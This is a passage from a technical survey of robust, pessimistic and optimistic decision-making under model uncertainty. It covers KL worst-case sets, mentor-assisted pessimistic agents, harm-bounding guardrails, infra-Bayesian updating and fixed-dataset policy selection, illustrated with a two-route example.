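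The guarantee also covers the option that the agent chooses. A disappointment about any option can occur only if KL(P̂ ‖ P) exceeds r, so one bound on the probability of that event covers every option, no matter how many the agent compares. This addresses the optimizer's curse without requiring a prior, whereas the Bayesian correction works only if the prior is right.

The divergence here is measured from the estimate to the alternative, the opposite of the direction used above for the routes. Van Parys and colleagues note that most earlier work used the same direction as the route example. Reversing it changes the worst rates for the two routes only slightly, to 0.493 for A and 0.240 for B with the same radii. But for a route with four successes in four trips, the set in the more common direction contains only a success rate of 1, because it excludes any outcome that never occurred in the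 record. In the direction that Van Parys and colleagues recommend, the worst rate is 0.562.

The theorem applies to a single decision with finitely many outcomes. It requires the samples to be independent draws from one fixed distribution and the predictions to vary continuously with the observed frequencies. It therefore does not cover policies with many steps or records in which each state depends on the previous one. It doesn't strictly cover the two routes either, because it assumes that each sample is informative about every option, and a trip on A gives no information about B.

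The optimality is also asymptotic. For finite samples with k possible outcomes, Van Parys and colleagues bound the probability of disappointment by (n+1)^k e^(−rn). For route A at a radius of ln(10)/100, this bound is about 1,020, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With only two outcomes, the Chernoff bound drops the factor (n+1)^k and gives 0.1, so 0.493 and 0.240 are valid lower limits at 90% confidence. With many outcomes, the agent would need a much larger radius for the general bound to be useful.

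A more basic objection to the criterion is that it fixes the rate r, so the set never shrinks. If an agent fixed r at 0.023 and saw route A succeed 60% of the time over a million trips, it would still value A at 0.493. The radius has to stay fixed for the probability of disappointment to fall exponentially. An agent that accepts a 10% chance of disappointment can let the radius shrink as 1/n, as in the examples above, but then a different notion of optimality applies. Van Parys and colleagues report that chi-square sets do as well as KL sets in Henry Lam's work on that kind of guarantee.

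The criterion also doesn't measure the reward the agent gives up. A Bayesian agent with the right prior gets less reward than it predicted about as often as it gets more, so it fails the test, even though no other rule has a higher expected reward under that prior. The theorem is therefore a good argument for planning on the KL worst case if the agent needs a reliable lower bound on its reward, but it doesn't show that such an agent gets more reward.

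### The charge of excessive caution

Critics of robust planning say that it sacrifices too much expected performance. Under a uniform prior, route B has a posterior mean of 0.667, and if A's rate is taken to be 0.6, B is the better route with a probability of about 0.66. The robust planner still takes A, which gives 0.067 fewer expected successes per trip. With the total variation sets used here, it would switch to B only if the confidence level were lowered below about 25%.

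Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, describe the dilemma behind this charge. If the radius is too small, the set may miss the true distribution and the floor is no longer valid. If it is too large, the floor is valid but so low that it says little. They propose that the agent maximize a weighted average,

β × (worst-case value) + (1−β) × (plug-in value)

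For the two routes with total variation sets, this is 0.600 − 0.107β for A and 0.750 − 0.536β for B. The agent takes B if β is below 0.35 and A if it is above. The rule is equivalent to plug-in planning with a worst-case penalty, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Averaging the two values can cancel their biases. The plug-in value of the chosen plan is too high on average, and with a large enough radius the worst-case value is too low, so some weight in between makes the average error zero. That weight depends on both biases, which depend on the true distribution, so an agent with four trips on B cannot calculate it and has to use judgement. Wang and colleagues' asymptotic results also require β to shrink to zero as data accumulate.

 

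In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor replace the single set with a nested sequence of sets, each with its own confidence level. The planner then maximizes the expected value under the worst probability distribution over the models that is consistent with those levels. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that a route's true rate is above one limit and 90% confident that it is above a lower one. The same inequality as before gives limits of 0.541 and 0.493 for A and 0.456 and 0.214 for B. In the worst case, the rate equals the first limit with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.4 and zero with probability 0.1. The values are then 0.468 for A and 0.313 for B. The planner still takes A, but the gap between the routes narrows from 0.279 to 0.155 because the planner no longer gives the lower limits full weight.

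Defenders can also reply that the worst-case value is a lower bound, not a forecast. Caution does no harm unless it changes the decision. When it does, choosing A over B loses 0.15 successes per trip if B's true rate is 0.75 but gains 0.10 if it is 0.50. B also doesn't need many more trips before the robust planner chooses it. With 15 successes in 20 trips, B's worst case would be 0.510, high enough for the planner to prefer it to A. However, a planner that always takes A won't collect those trips itself.

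Planning less cautiously for distributions inside the set does not protect against distributions outside it. If snow has cut route A's true rate to 0.40 since the hundred trips were recorded, the floor of 0.493 is false, and a more realistic shape for the set or a better-chosen weight would not correct it.

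## Worst-case planning when the true environment may be in no hypothesis

An agent can guard against changes such as the snowfall by considering a much broader range of models, including some in which the weather changes or a road closes without warning, and planning for the worst case among those that remain probable given the data. This still relies on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, drops that assumption and uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

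### A pessimistic Bayesian agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a prior over a countable set of models. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined share of the posterior exceeds a chosen threshold β. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, then follows the policy with the highest score. The models' predictions can depend on the whole history, so the environment need not be a Markov decision process. It may also contain traps.

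Suppose the agent considers only success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for each route, all equally probable at first. After the recorded trips, A's rate is almost certainly 0.6. For B, the posterior is 0.44 for a rate of 0.8, 0.37 for 0.6, 0.16 for 0.4 and 0.03 for 0.2. With β = 0.9, the agent keeps the three most probable rates for B. The lowest is 0.4, which is below A's 0.6, so it takes A. With β = 0.4, it keeps only the most probable rate, 0.8, and takes B, as a plug-in planner would.

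Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can hand control to a mentor (a person or a trusted policy). The remedy of Cohen, Catt and Hutter also uses a mentor, but with a different rule for when to hand over control. Here, at each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and computes how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It hands over control if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

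Like that earlier agent, this one achieves mentor-level performance, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero, both with probability 1. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy both have positive prior probability. It also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive number, which ensures that a zero value makes the agent ask for help only finitely many times.

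The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1−β) / (c·w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c depends on E. The old bridge shows where this comes from. The agent's set of models includes a copy of the true environment that differs only after the first crossing, when all rewards become zero forever. Until someone crosses, the copy and the true environment make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities, which is c. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers, and crossing is worth zero in the worst case. The agent then does something else, or asks the mentor if every action is worth zero.

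To ensure that such copies exist, Cohen and Hutter include in the set every model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits. A program must also be able to recognize E within similar limits, but the designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the posterior on the true environment is already high when the agent takes over. The theorem also covers harmless events, so the agent would refuse to be the first to cross a safe bridge.

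A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent takes the better one more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long this takes, and with a rich set of models the agent needs far too much computation to run.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply a similar idea to a guardrail, a check that rejects an action if its probability of causing harm may exceed a threshold. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it using the theories that remain plausible given the data.

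If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, this theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

An agent's observations usually depend on its own earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't assume independent observations. The guardrail keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all theories that rank at least as high, itself included. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory is in this set at every step. While it is, the highest prediction of harm in the set is never lower than the true theory's. The proof uses the fact that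 the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior doesn't rise on average, so the posterior has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times the prior.

If harm means a failed trip on route B, the four possible success rates give these estimates:

| Rule | Estimated harm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.36 | None |
| Highest posterior × harm | 0.40 | After an unknown number of trips |
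| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.60 | Probability of at least 0.60 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.02 | 0.80 | Probability of at least 0.92 |

The stronger guarantee comes from including a success rate of 0.2, which has a posterior probability of only 3%.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions, where an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The agent started with 1,024 equally probable reward vectors, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. At values of α near zero, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. At high values, it usually underestimated the harm from dangerous actions. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment gives little reason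 to prefer the worst-case guardrail at settings that leave the agent free to act.

Both bounds assume that the true theory has positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the set doesn't contain the true theory, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. The closest theory may still predict too little harm, just as a single average rate for route A would underestimate the harm at the worst hour.

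### When every hypothesis is false

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example where no amount of data helps. A Bayesian agent assumes that coin flips are independent and that every bias is equally likely. The actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips, the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. At the end of every run, the agent assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't occur in the next run.

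A larger set of hypotheses would fix this case, since a short program can generate the sequence. Gelb argues that this won't always work for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and possibly other agents at least as complex. A model of everything would have to be more complex than the agent that holds it.

A commenter on Gelb's post objects that a learner doesn't always need to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but querying the function on one fully connected network reveals which it is. A respondent accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and argues that a set of hypotheses that people can specify and an agent can learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description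 of the universe. That seems right for open-ended environments but is less clear for a board game or a simulator.

### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor (a pseudonym) and Vanessa Kosoy propose that the agent learn properties of the environment instead of the whole environment. For example, a hypothesis about a string of bits might be that every second bit is 0. This hypothesis allows any distribution over the other bits, so it can be true even if the agent could never predict them. Formally, a hypothesis is a closed convex set of distributions, and it is true if the actual distribution is in the set.

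If route A's success rate varies between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the hour of departure, no single rate is correct for every trip. The hypothesis that A succeeds with probability at least 0.5 on every trip is still true, whatever causes the variation.

The agent evaluates a plan by its lower expectation. For a set Ψ of distributions and a reward f,

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

This is the same worst case as in robust decision processes, but the set need not surround an estimate or have a radius.

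An agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. An ordinary mixture gives each hypothesis a probability and averages their lower expectations. A Knightian mixture assigns no probabilities and takes the lowest of those expectations. Suppose one hypothesis gives route B a success rate of at least 0.7 and another at least 0.2. An ordinary mixture with equal weights values B at 0.45, while a Knightian mixture values it at 0.2. Mixtures can also contain other mixtures, so the agent can use probabilities only where it has grounds for them.

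### Updating on an observation

Conditioning every distribution in the set on what the agent has seen can lead the agent to abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Kosoy show this with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments, Copy or Reverse Heads, it is in. In Copy, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin lands heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says.

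If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is best, because it helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. Suppose the agent plans to do that, but the coin lands heads. If the agent now ignores the tails branch, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it has no reason to prefer either. But before the toss, the two answers had different values as parts of a complete plan.

Infra-Bayesian updating therefore keeps the value of the branch that didn't occur. The tails branch had a probability of one half, so the plan to say "tails" there contributed 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The heads branch adds one half of the reward that the agent gets now:

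| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", which matches the best fixed plan it could have made before the toss. It could do better by randomizing, since saying "tails" with probability 3/4 after heads guarantees 0.625. Diffractor and Kosoy leave out randomization because they don't want to assume that an agent has a source of randomness the environment can't read.

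To store this extra value, the theory replaces each distribution μ with an affine measure, or a-measure, which consists of a scaled distribution λμ and an offset b. It assigns a reward f the value

λE_μ[f] + b

After an observation, the update removes from μ the branches that didn't occur and adds their expected reward to b. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers. If the set contains just one distribution, the update is the same as Bayes' rule.

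The drawback is that the agent's beliefs are no longer separate from its goals, because the offset depends on the reward function and on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If it had planned to say "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and saying "heads" after heads would be the better choice.

### A regret bound for partial hypotheses

A true but vague hypothesis is useful only if the agent can learn to exploit it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that takes an action in each of T rounds, sees an outcome and computes a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns each action a convex set of outcome distributions. M is true if, in every round, the actual outcome distribution is in the set for the action taken, whatever happened before. Within these sets, the environment may change from round to round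 and even respond to the agent's past behaviour.

Let f(M, a) be the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a. The regret of a learning method π is

max over environments consistent with M of [ T · max over a of f(M, a) − E(total reward of π) ]

The agent's reward is thus compared with the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. If A succeeds with probability at least 0.5 on every trip, and no true hypothesis guarantees more, the benchmark for 1,000 trips is 500 successes. An agent that knew the effect of the hour might succeed 700 times, but the bound doesn't guarantee that. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because in some robust decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

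For every hypothesis M in the agent's class, their method's regret is at most

2T · dec(ε) + L + 2Tδ, where ε = √(K/T)

The method keeps an estimate of what each action leads to. K limits the total discrepancy between the estimates and any true hypothesis, and L limits how much the estimates overstate the reward. Each limit holds with probability at least 1−δ. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how hard the problem is. It is the most by which the reward guaranteed under a hypothesis that is hard to distinguish from the estimate can exceed the reward the agent expects, when the agent chooses its action probabilities to minimize this gap. "Hard to distinguish" means, roughly, that the hypothesis's average squared distance from the estimate is at most ε² under those probabilities. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and K grows only logarithmically, the first term grows roughly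 with √T.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning. For a finite class of m hypotheses, this gives K = ln(2m/δ) and an L proportional to √T. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, K is 14.5 and L is about 538, or 0.054 per round.

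For robust decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of N steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order N√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms, where T is here the number of episodes. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new result assumes a limit on the reward available in an episode, and the method isn't computationally efficient. Their lower bounds don't match the upper bounds, but they are tight enough to show which classes allow regret to grow more slowly than some power of T below 1, if good estimates are possible.

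Like R-max's guarantee, this guarantee is useless where a mistake can be irreversible. If crossing the bridge can permanently destroy the vehicle, a true hypothesis has to allow for histories after which route A always fails, so the benchmark falls to zero.

### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that uses a-measures, both kinds of mixture and the update above. With a single a-measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

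Aryal and colleagues then gave the agent two arms (actions with random rewards) whose success rates could change at every step, one between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always took the second arm, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents chose the first arm, but only because their priors put all the probability on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

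The main experiment used two arms with fixed success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent didn't know which was which. A risky world differed from a safe one only in that the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run had 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe. The Bayesian agents in this table always took the action with the highest expected reward.

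| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a very wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's. A regret of that size means that it took the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

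The Bayesian agent fails only if its prior is badly wrong. The trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, so an agent that knows which arm is better will avoid the trapped one if it assigns risky worlds a probability above 4%. The true world was also always among the hypotheses, so this tests the effect of wrong priors, not of an environment that no hypothesis describes.

The implementation handles only problems without states, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also report that the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it doesn't achieve the slower growth that Appel and Kosoy prove possible.

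### Whether a wide set leads to inaction

Critics object that, for any action, a cautious agent can find some hypothesis under which that action is a bad idea, so it will do nothing. Suppose staying at home is worth 0.2 for certain, and one hypothesis allows anything to happen on the roads. In a Knightian mixture, that hypothesis lowers the value of every trip to 0, so the agent stays at home.

An ordinary mixture of hypotheses makes the agent less pessimistic. If the agent gives probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that anything can happen and 0.5 to the hypothesis that route A succeeds at least half the time, A is worth 0.25 and the agent goes. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism therefore say that it assumes the worst only about what the agent cannot learn. But if the agent gives probability 0.7 to the hypothesis that anything can happen, A is worth only 0.15 and the agent stays at home.

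Learning provides a better answer. If A succeeds at least half the time, an agent that never leaves home has a regret of at least 0.3 per round forever, so a method whose regret grows more slowly than T can't stay home forever. Appel and Kosoy's method avoids this because it also assigns value to actions that would help distinguish hypotheses, whereas an agent that only maximizes its lower expectation may never try the road. This works only if a bad trip does no lasting damage. If it might, Cohen and Hutter's agent can turn to its mentor. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a mentor as a way to limit overcaution in their guardrail, but they leave that problem open.

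### Whether averaging the set would do as well

A Bayesian can reply that an agent with a set of distributions should put a prior on the set and average over it. This works in the problem with two changing arms, where a uniform prior leads to the same choice without considering the worst case. Gelb responds with a bet in which averaging fails.

An agent called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and chooses one to ask. The other player can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, has a joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet affects neither. Whichever question Omega asks, he gives at least one answer a probability of one half or more, so he bets, expecting to gain at least 5 cents.

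But Omega can predict Bob's answer to each question, and it asks one that he would get wrong if there is one. Bob would answer both correctly only a quarter of the time, so his expected result is 1.10/4 − 3/4, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, keeps all the distributions that Bob could have chosen. For every way of betting, some distribution in her set makes her lose on average, so she refuses to bet. If she averaged her distributions, she would get a single distribution of the kind Bob uses, and she would bet.

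Bob could avoid these losses by giving some probability to the hypothesis that Omega's choice depends on his bet. Gelb considers this an odd causal structure to assume, but it accurately describes an opponent who predicts Bob, and repeated losses would be evidence for it. The example therefore shows that averaging over Ingrid's set is a mistake, not that every Bayesian would lose. The case for sets is stronger when the opponent is too complex for the agent to model, because the agent may then be unable to write down the hypothesis that would prevent its losses.

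## Optimism and robustness compared on a fixed dataset

Unlike Omega, which chose its question after predicting the bet, a road doesn't change in response to a driver's plans. When an agent has only a fixed dataset, an optimistic decision can earn more on average than one based on its estimate or on a worst case, even though the agent can't learn from an optimistic mistake.

### One parameter from best case to worst case

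Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, put optimistic and robust planners on a single scale. A planner chooses a decision x, such as how much stock to order, and gets a reward f(x, Y) that depends on an unknown outcome Y. It has n independent samples of Y, and their frequencies P̂ are the reference distribution. Instead of a radius, there is a price for departing from P̂, which grows with the divergence D(Q, P̂) of the alternative distribution Q. A parameter κ determines how high the price is. If κ is positive, the planner solves

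max over x of min over Q of [ E_Q f(x, Y) + D(Q, P̂)/κ ]

and if κ is negative, it solves

max over x of max over Q of [ E_Q f(x, Y) + D(Q, P̂)/κ ]

The first problem is robust planning with a penalty. Gotoh and colleagues call the second "distributionally optimistic optimization". As κ approaches zero from either side, the penalty for departing from the data becomes too large, and the decision approaches that of the plug-in planner, known in this literature as sample average approximation (the SAA of the title).

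They then compare average rewards on new data, where the average also runs over the datasets that the planner might have received. For a smooth, concave reward and a small κ, their analysis gives approximately

reward at κ = plug-in reward + ρκ/2n − cκ²

where c is positive and ρ can have either sign. If ρ is positive, a little robustness beats plug-in planning. If it is negative, a little optimism does.

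This happens because the decision varies from one dataset to another, and that variation reduces reward. For example, a shop that orders too much half the time and too little the other half earns less than one that always orders the amount in between. Changing κ changes both the average decision and how much the decision varies. The reward curve is flat at its peak, so a small move away from the best decision reduces reward only by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the move, while the change in variance is roughly proportional to κ.

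Suppose a decision's loss is its squared distance from the best decision, and the plug-in decision has no bias and a variance of 1. Its average loss is then 1. If a shift of 0.1 in one direction reduces the variance to 0.95, the average loss falls to 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96. If the same shift in the other direction raises the variance to 1.05, the average loss rises to 1.06. With this kind of loss, robustness or optimism lowers the average loss only if it reduces the decision's variance, whether or not the perturbed distribution is realistic.

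### An inventory problem where optimism wins

Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that buys units at 9, sells them at 10 and gets nothing for unsold stock. With probability 0.9, demand is at least 250 units, and it then exceeds 250 by 10 on average. Otherwise it falls short by about 60 on average. They generated 5,000 datasets of 30 demands each and calculated decisions for a range of κ. The plug-in planner earned 189 on average, and no robust planner did better. The best planner was optimistic, with κ = −0.0013, and earned 193.

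Optimism helps because of the shape of the demand distribution. The best order is 250, because the 250th unit sells with a probability of about 0.9 and so just covers its cost. With 30 samples, the plug-in planner orders an amount between the third and fourth lowest demands in its data. In about 35% of datasets, four or more demands fall below 250, so the planner orders too little, often by a wide margin because low demands are spread out. An optimistic planner gives the low demands less weight and orders more. Its order tends to land near 250, where the data are dense, so the order varies less across datasets.

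The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. With the stated parameters, no order can earn more than about 191 on average, so the figure of 193 must include some simulation error. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because it requires a smooth reward and this reward has a kink where the order equals demand.

Gotoh and colleagues measure a decision's sensitivity to model error by how fast its expected reward falls as the distribution moves away from the data in the worst direction. For the divergences they use, this rate is proportional to the variance of the reward, and it is always higher for a slightly optimistic decision than for the plug-in one. The best κ and the added sensitivity both shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the gain in average reward from optimism shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The sensitivity added per unit of reward gained therefore grows in proportion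 to n.

The planner also has to work out whether to be optimistic or robust. A common method is the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by resampling the original one and checks which κ would have done best. Gotoh and colleagues tested this on 500 datasets at each sample size. With 15 samples, the bootstrap found the right sign 49% of the time, which is about chance, and its estimate of κ averaged 0.014 when the best value was −0.0016. With 30 samples, it found the right sign 88% of the time. A planner that is wrongly optimistic loses some reward and becomes more sensitive to model error.

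In other problems, robustness raises the average reward. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a Wasserstein planner earned more on average than the plug-in planner at every sample size, over 50 trials per size. A more conservative planner earned the most when there were few samples but fell behind both as the number of samples grew. In a problem with several stages, *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) also found that robust decisions earned more on average, and their results varied less. For at least one of that paper's comparisons, the researchers tuned the robust planners by their performance on new data. A planner with only a small fixed dataset would have to estimate that performance, and would face the same difficulty as in the inventory problem.

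### Why the advantage vanishes in large samples

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) seems to contradict all this. Lam proves that penalties on the decision, robust planning with a radius that shrinks to zero, and similar adjustments to Bayesian methods cannot improve on plug-in planning when the sample is large, the problem is smooth and the number of decision variables is fixed.

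Lam also shows that the plug-in planner's regret is at least as good as the adjusted planner's in terms of second-order stochastic dominance, not just on average. This means that for any measure of harm that rises with regret at a constant or increasing rate, the plug-in planner's average harm is no higher, apart from an error that becomes negligible. The adjustment therefore provides no benefit even when large regrets are weighted especially heavily.

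The main idea is visible with a single decision variable. Let e be the error in the plug-in decision, s the shift caused by optimism or robustness, and h the curvature of the reward at its peak. The regret after the shift is about

h(e + s)²/2 = he²/2 + hes + hs²/2

The first term on the right is the plug-in planner's regret. The middle term makes the regret more variable but averages zero, because in large samples e is as likely to be positive as negative. The last term is never negative. A shift in either direction therefore increases both the average regret and its variability.

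This calculation leaves out the shift's effect on the variance of e, which produced the gain in the inventory problem. Gotoh and colleagues point this out, but they agree with Lam that as the dataset grows, the plug-in planner's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the possible gain in proportion to 1/n². The planner can therefore gain something with a moderate dataset but almost nothing with a very large one. With a very small dataset, it can't determine which direction to move in.

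Lam's result concerns regret, not the accuracy of the planner's forecast. As *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes, a plug-in planner can still overestimate the value of its decision however large the sample, so it could reasonably keep that decision and use a worst case only to state how much reward it can rely on.

Neither theorem covers the choice between routes A and B. Unlike the size of an order, this choice can't change by a small amount, and a small κ usually leaves it unchanged.

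### Choosing among a few actions

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a problem much closer to the two routes. The agent has k actions and a record of independent rewards for each, with n(i) rewards for action i. It has to make one final choice, and it takes the action with the highest value of

observed mean of action i + α/√n(i)

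The agent is optimistic when α is positive, pessimistic when α is negative, and a plug-in planner when α is zero. Route A scores 0.60 + 0.1α and route B scores 0.75 + 0.5α, so the agent takes B if α is above −0.375. With one-sided margins at 90% confidence, α is −1.07 for the pessimist, which takes A, and 1.07 for the optimist, which takes B.

Xiao and colleagues first compare these rules by their highest regret over all environments. For any rule, some environment makes the regret at least a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of records for the least-tried action. Every rule whose α lies in a certain range around zero has a highest regret within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound, so optimistic, pessimistic and plug-in rules are all minimax optimal up to that factor. The least-tried action can cause high regret under either optimism or pessimism, because a pessimistic agent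 may reject it when it is the best and an optimistic agent may take it when it is bad.

The result is too coarse to justify choosing one rule over another. By its standard, two rules are equally good even if one has ten times the regret of the other, as long as that factor stays constant. With two actions, the upper bound on regret falls below 1, the most the agent could lose, only after the least-tried action has been tried about 210 times, and Route B has been tried four times.

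The rules behave very differently in particular environments. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action has many observations. The optimistic rule does well if every action worse than some good action has many observations, because it can then rule the bad ones out, but this condition is harder to meet. Suppose there are ten actions, of which a random five have very many observations and the other five have one each. Xiao and colleagues show that their regret bound is then lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with a probability of at least 251/252, because the optimistic rule does as well only if the five actions with many observations are the five worst.

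With two actions, the same formula gives only one half. The formula compares bounds on regret rather than regret itself, but simulations agreed with it. The optimistic and pessimistic rules each did best in half of the environments with two actions, and the pessimistic rule's share approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

For agents that keep collecting data, some rules come close to the best possible regret in every environment, in a long-run sense. Xiao and colleagues prove that no such rule exists for a fixed dataset. They construct two mirror-image environments, one where the first action is better and one where the second is. A rule that favours the first action does extremely well in one environment and badly in the other. No single rule can match the rules specialised to each environment, and in at least one of them the ratio between its regret and the specialised rule's grows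 without limit as the dataset gets larger.

That ratio has no practical importance here. With 100 records for each action, the mean rewards in the constructed environments are 1 and 0, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. A plug-in planner would therefore choose the wrong action less than once in a trillion tries, though the specialist's regret is far smaller still. The theorem does show, however, that an agent can't settle the choice between optimism and pessimism by looking for a rule that is always nearly the best.

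### The case for pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, come out clearly in favour of pessimism. They judge a rule by how small a regret it can guarantee with high probability, given the uncertainty in the data. Let v(x) be the true value of plan x, v̂(x) its estimated value and x* the best plan. The regret of a planner that picks the highest estimate is at most

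min over x of [ (v(x*) − v(x)) + (v(x) − v̂(x)) ] + max over x of [ v̂(x) − v(x) ]

The first part is small if there is at least one good plan that the planner doesn't underestimate much, but the second is small only if the planner doesn't overestimate *any* plan much. If the true rates for routes A and B are 0.60 and 0.50 and the estimates are 0.60 and 0.75, the first part is −0.15 and the second is 0.25. Their sum is 0.10, which is what the agent loses by taking B.

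Overestimates are therefore more dangerous than underestimates, and a pessimist accepts more underestimates to avoid overestimates. To do this, it has to subtract more from the estimated value of plans with weaker evidence.

Buckman and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has been tried 10,000 times. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has been tried once. At least one of these 999 actions will almost certainly have succeeded on its only trial, giving it an observed success rate of 1, which is higher than the first action's. The plug-in planner chooses that action and then succeeds about 1% of the time, while a pessimistic planner chooses the first action.

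The example is a strong objection to plug-in planning but not to averaging over models. Under a uniform prior, an action with one success in one trial has a posterior mean of 2/3, so a Bayesian agent would also take the first action.

Buckman and colleagues argue that such an extreme record resembles many real tasks with a small number of actions per state. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and the data often come from a few similar policies. Most policies are bad, so a policy that looks good because of an estimation error is probably bad. This argument adds an assumption about the environment, a kind of prior, to the bound.

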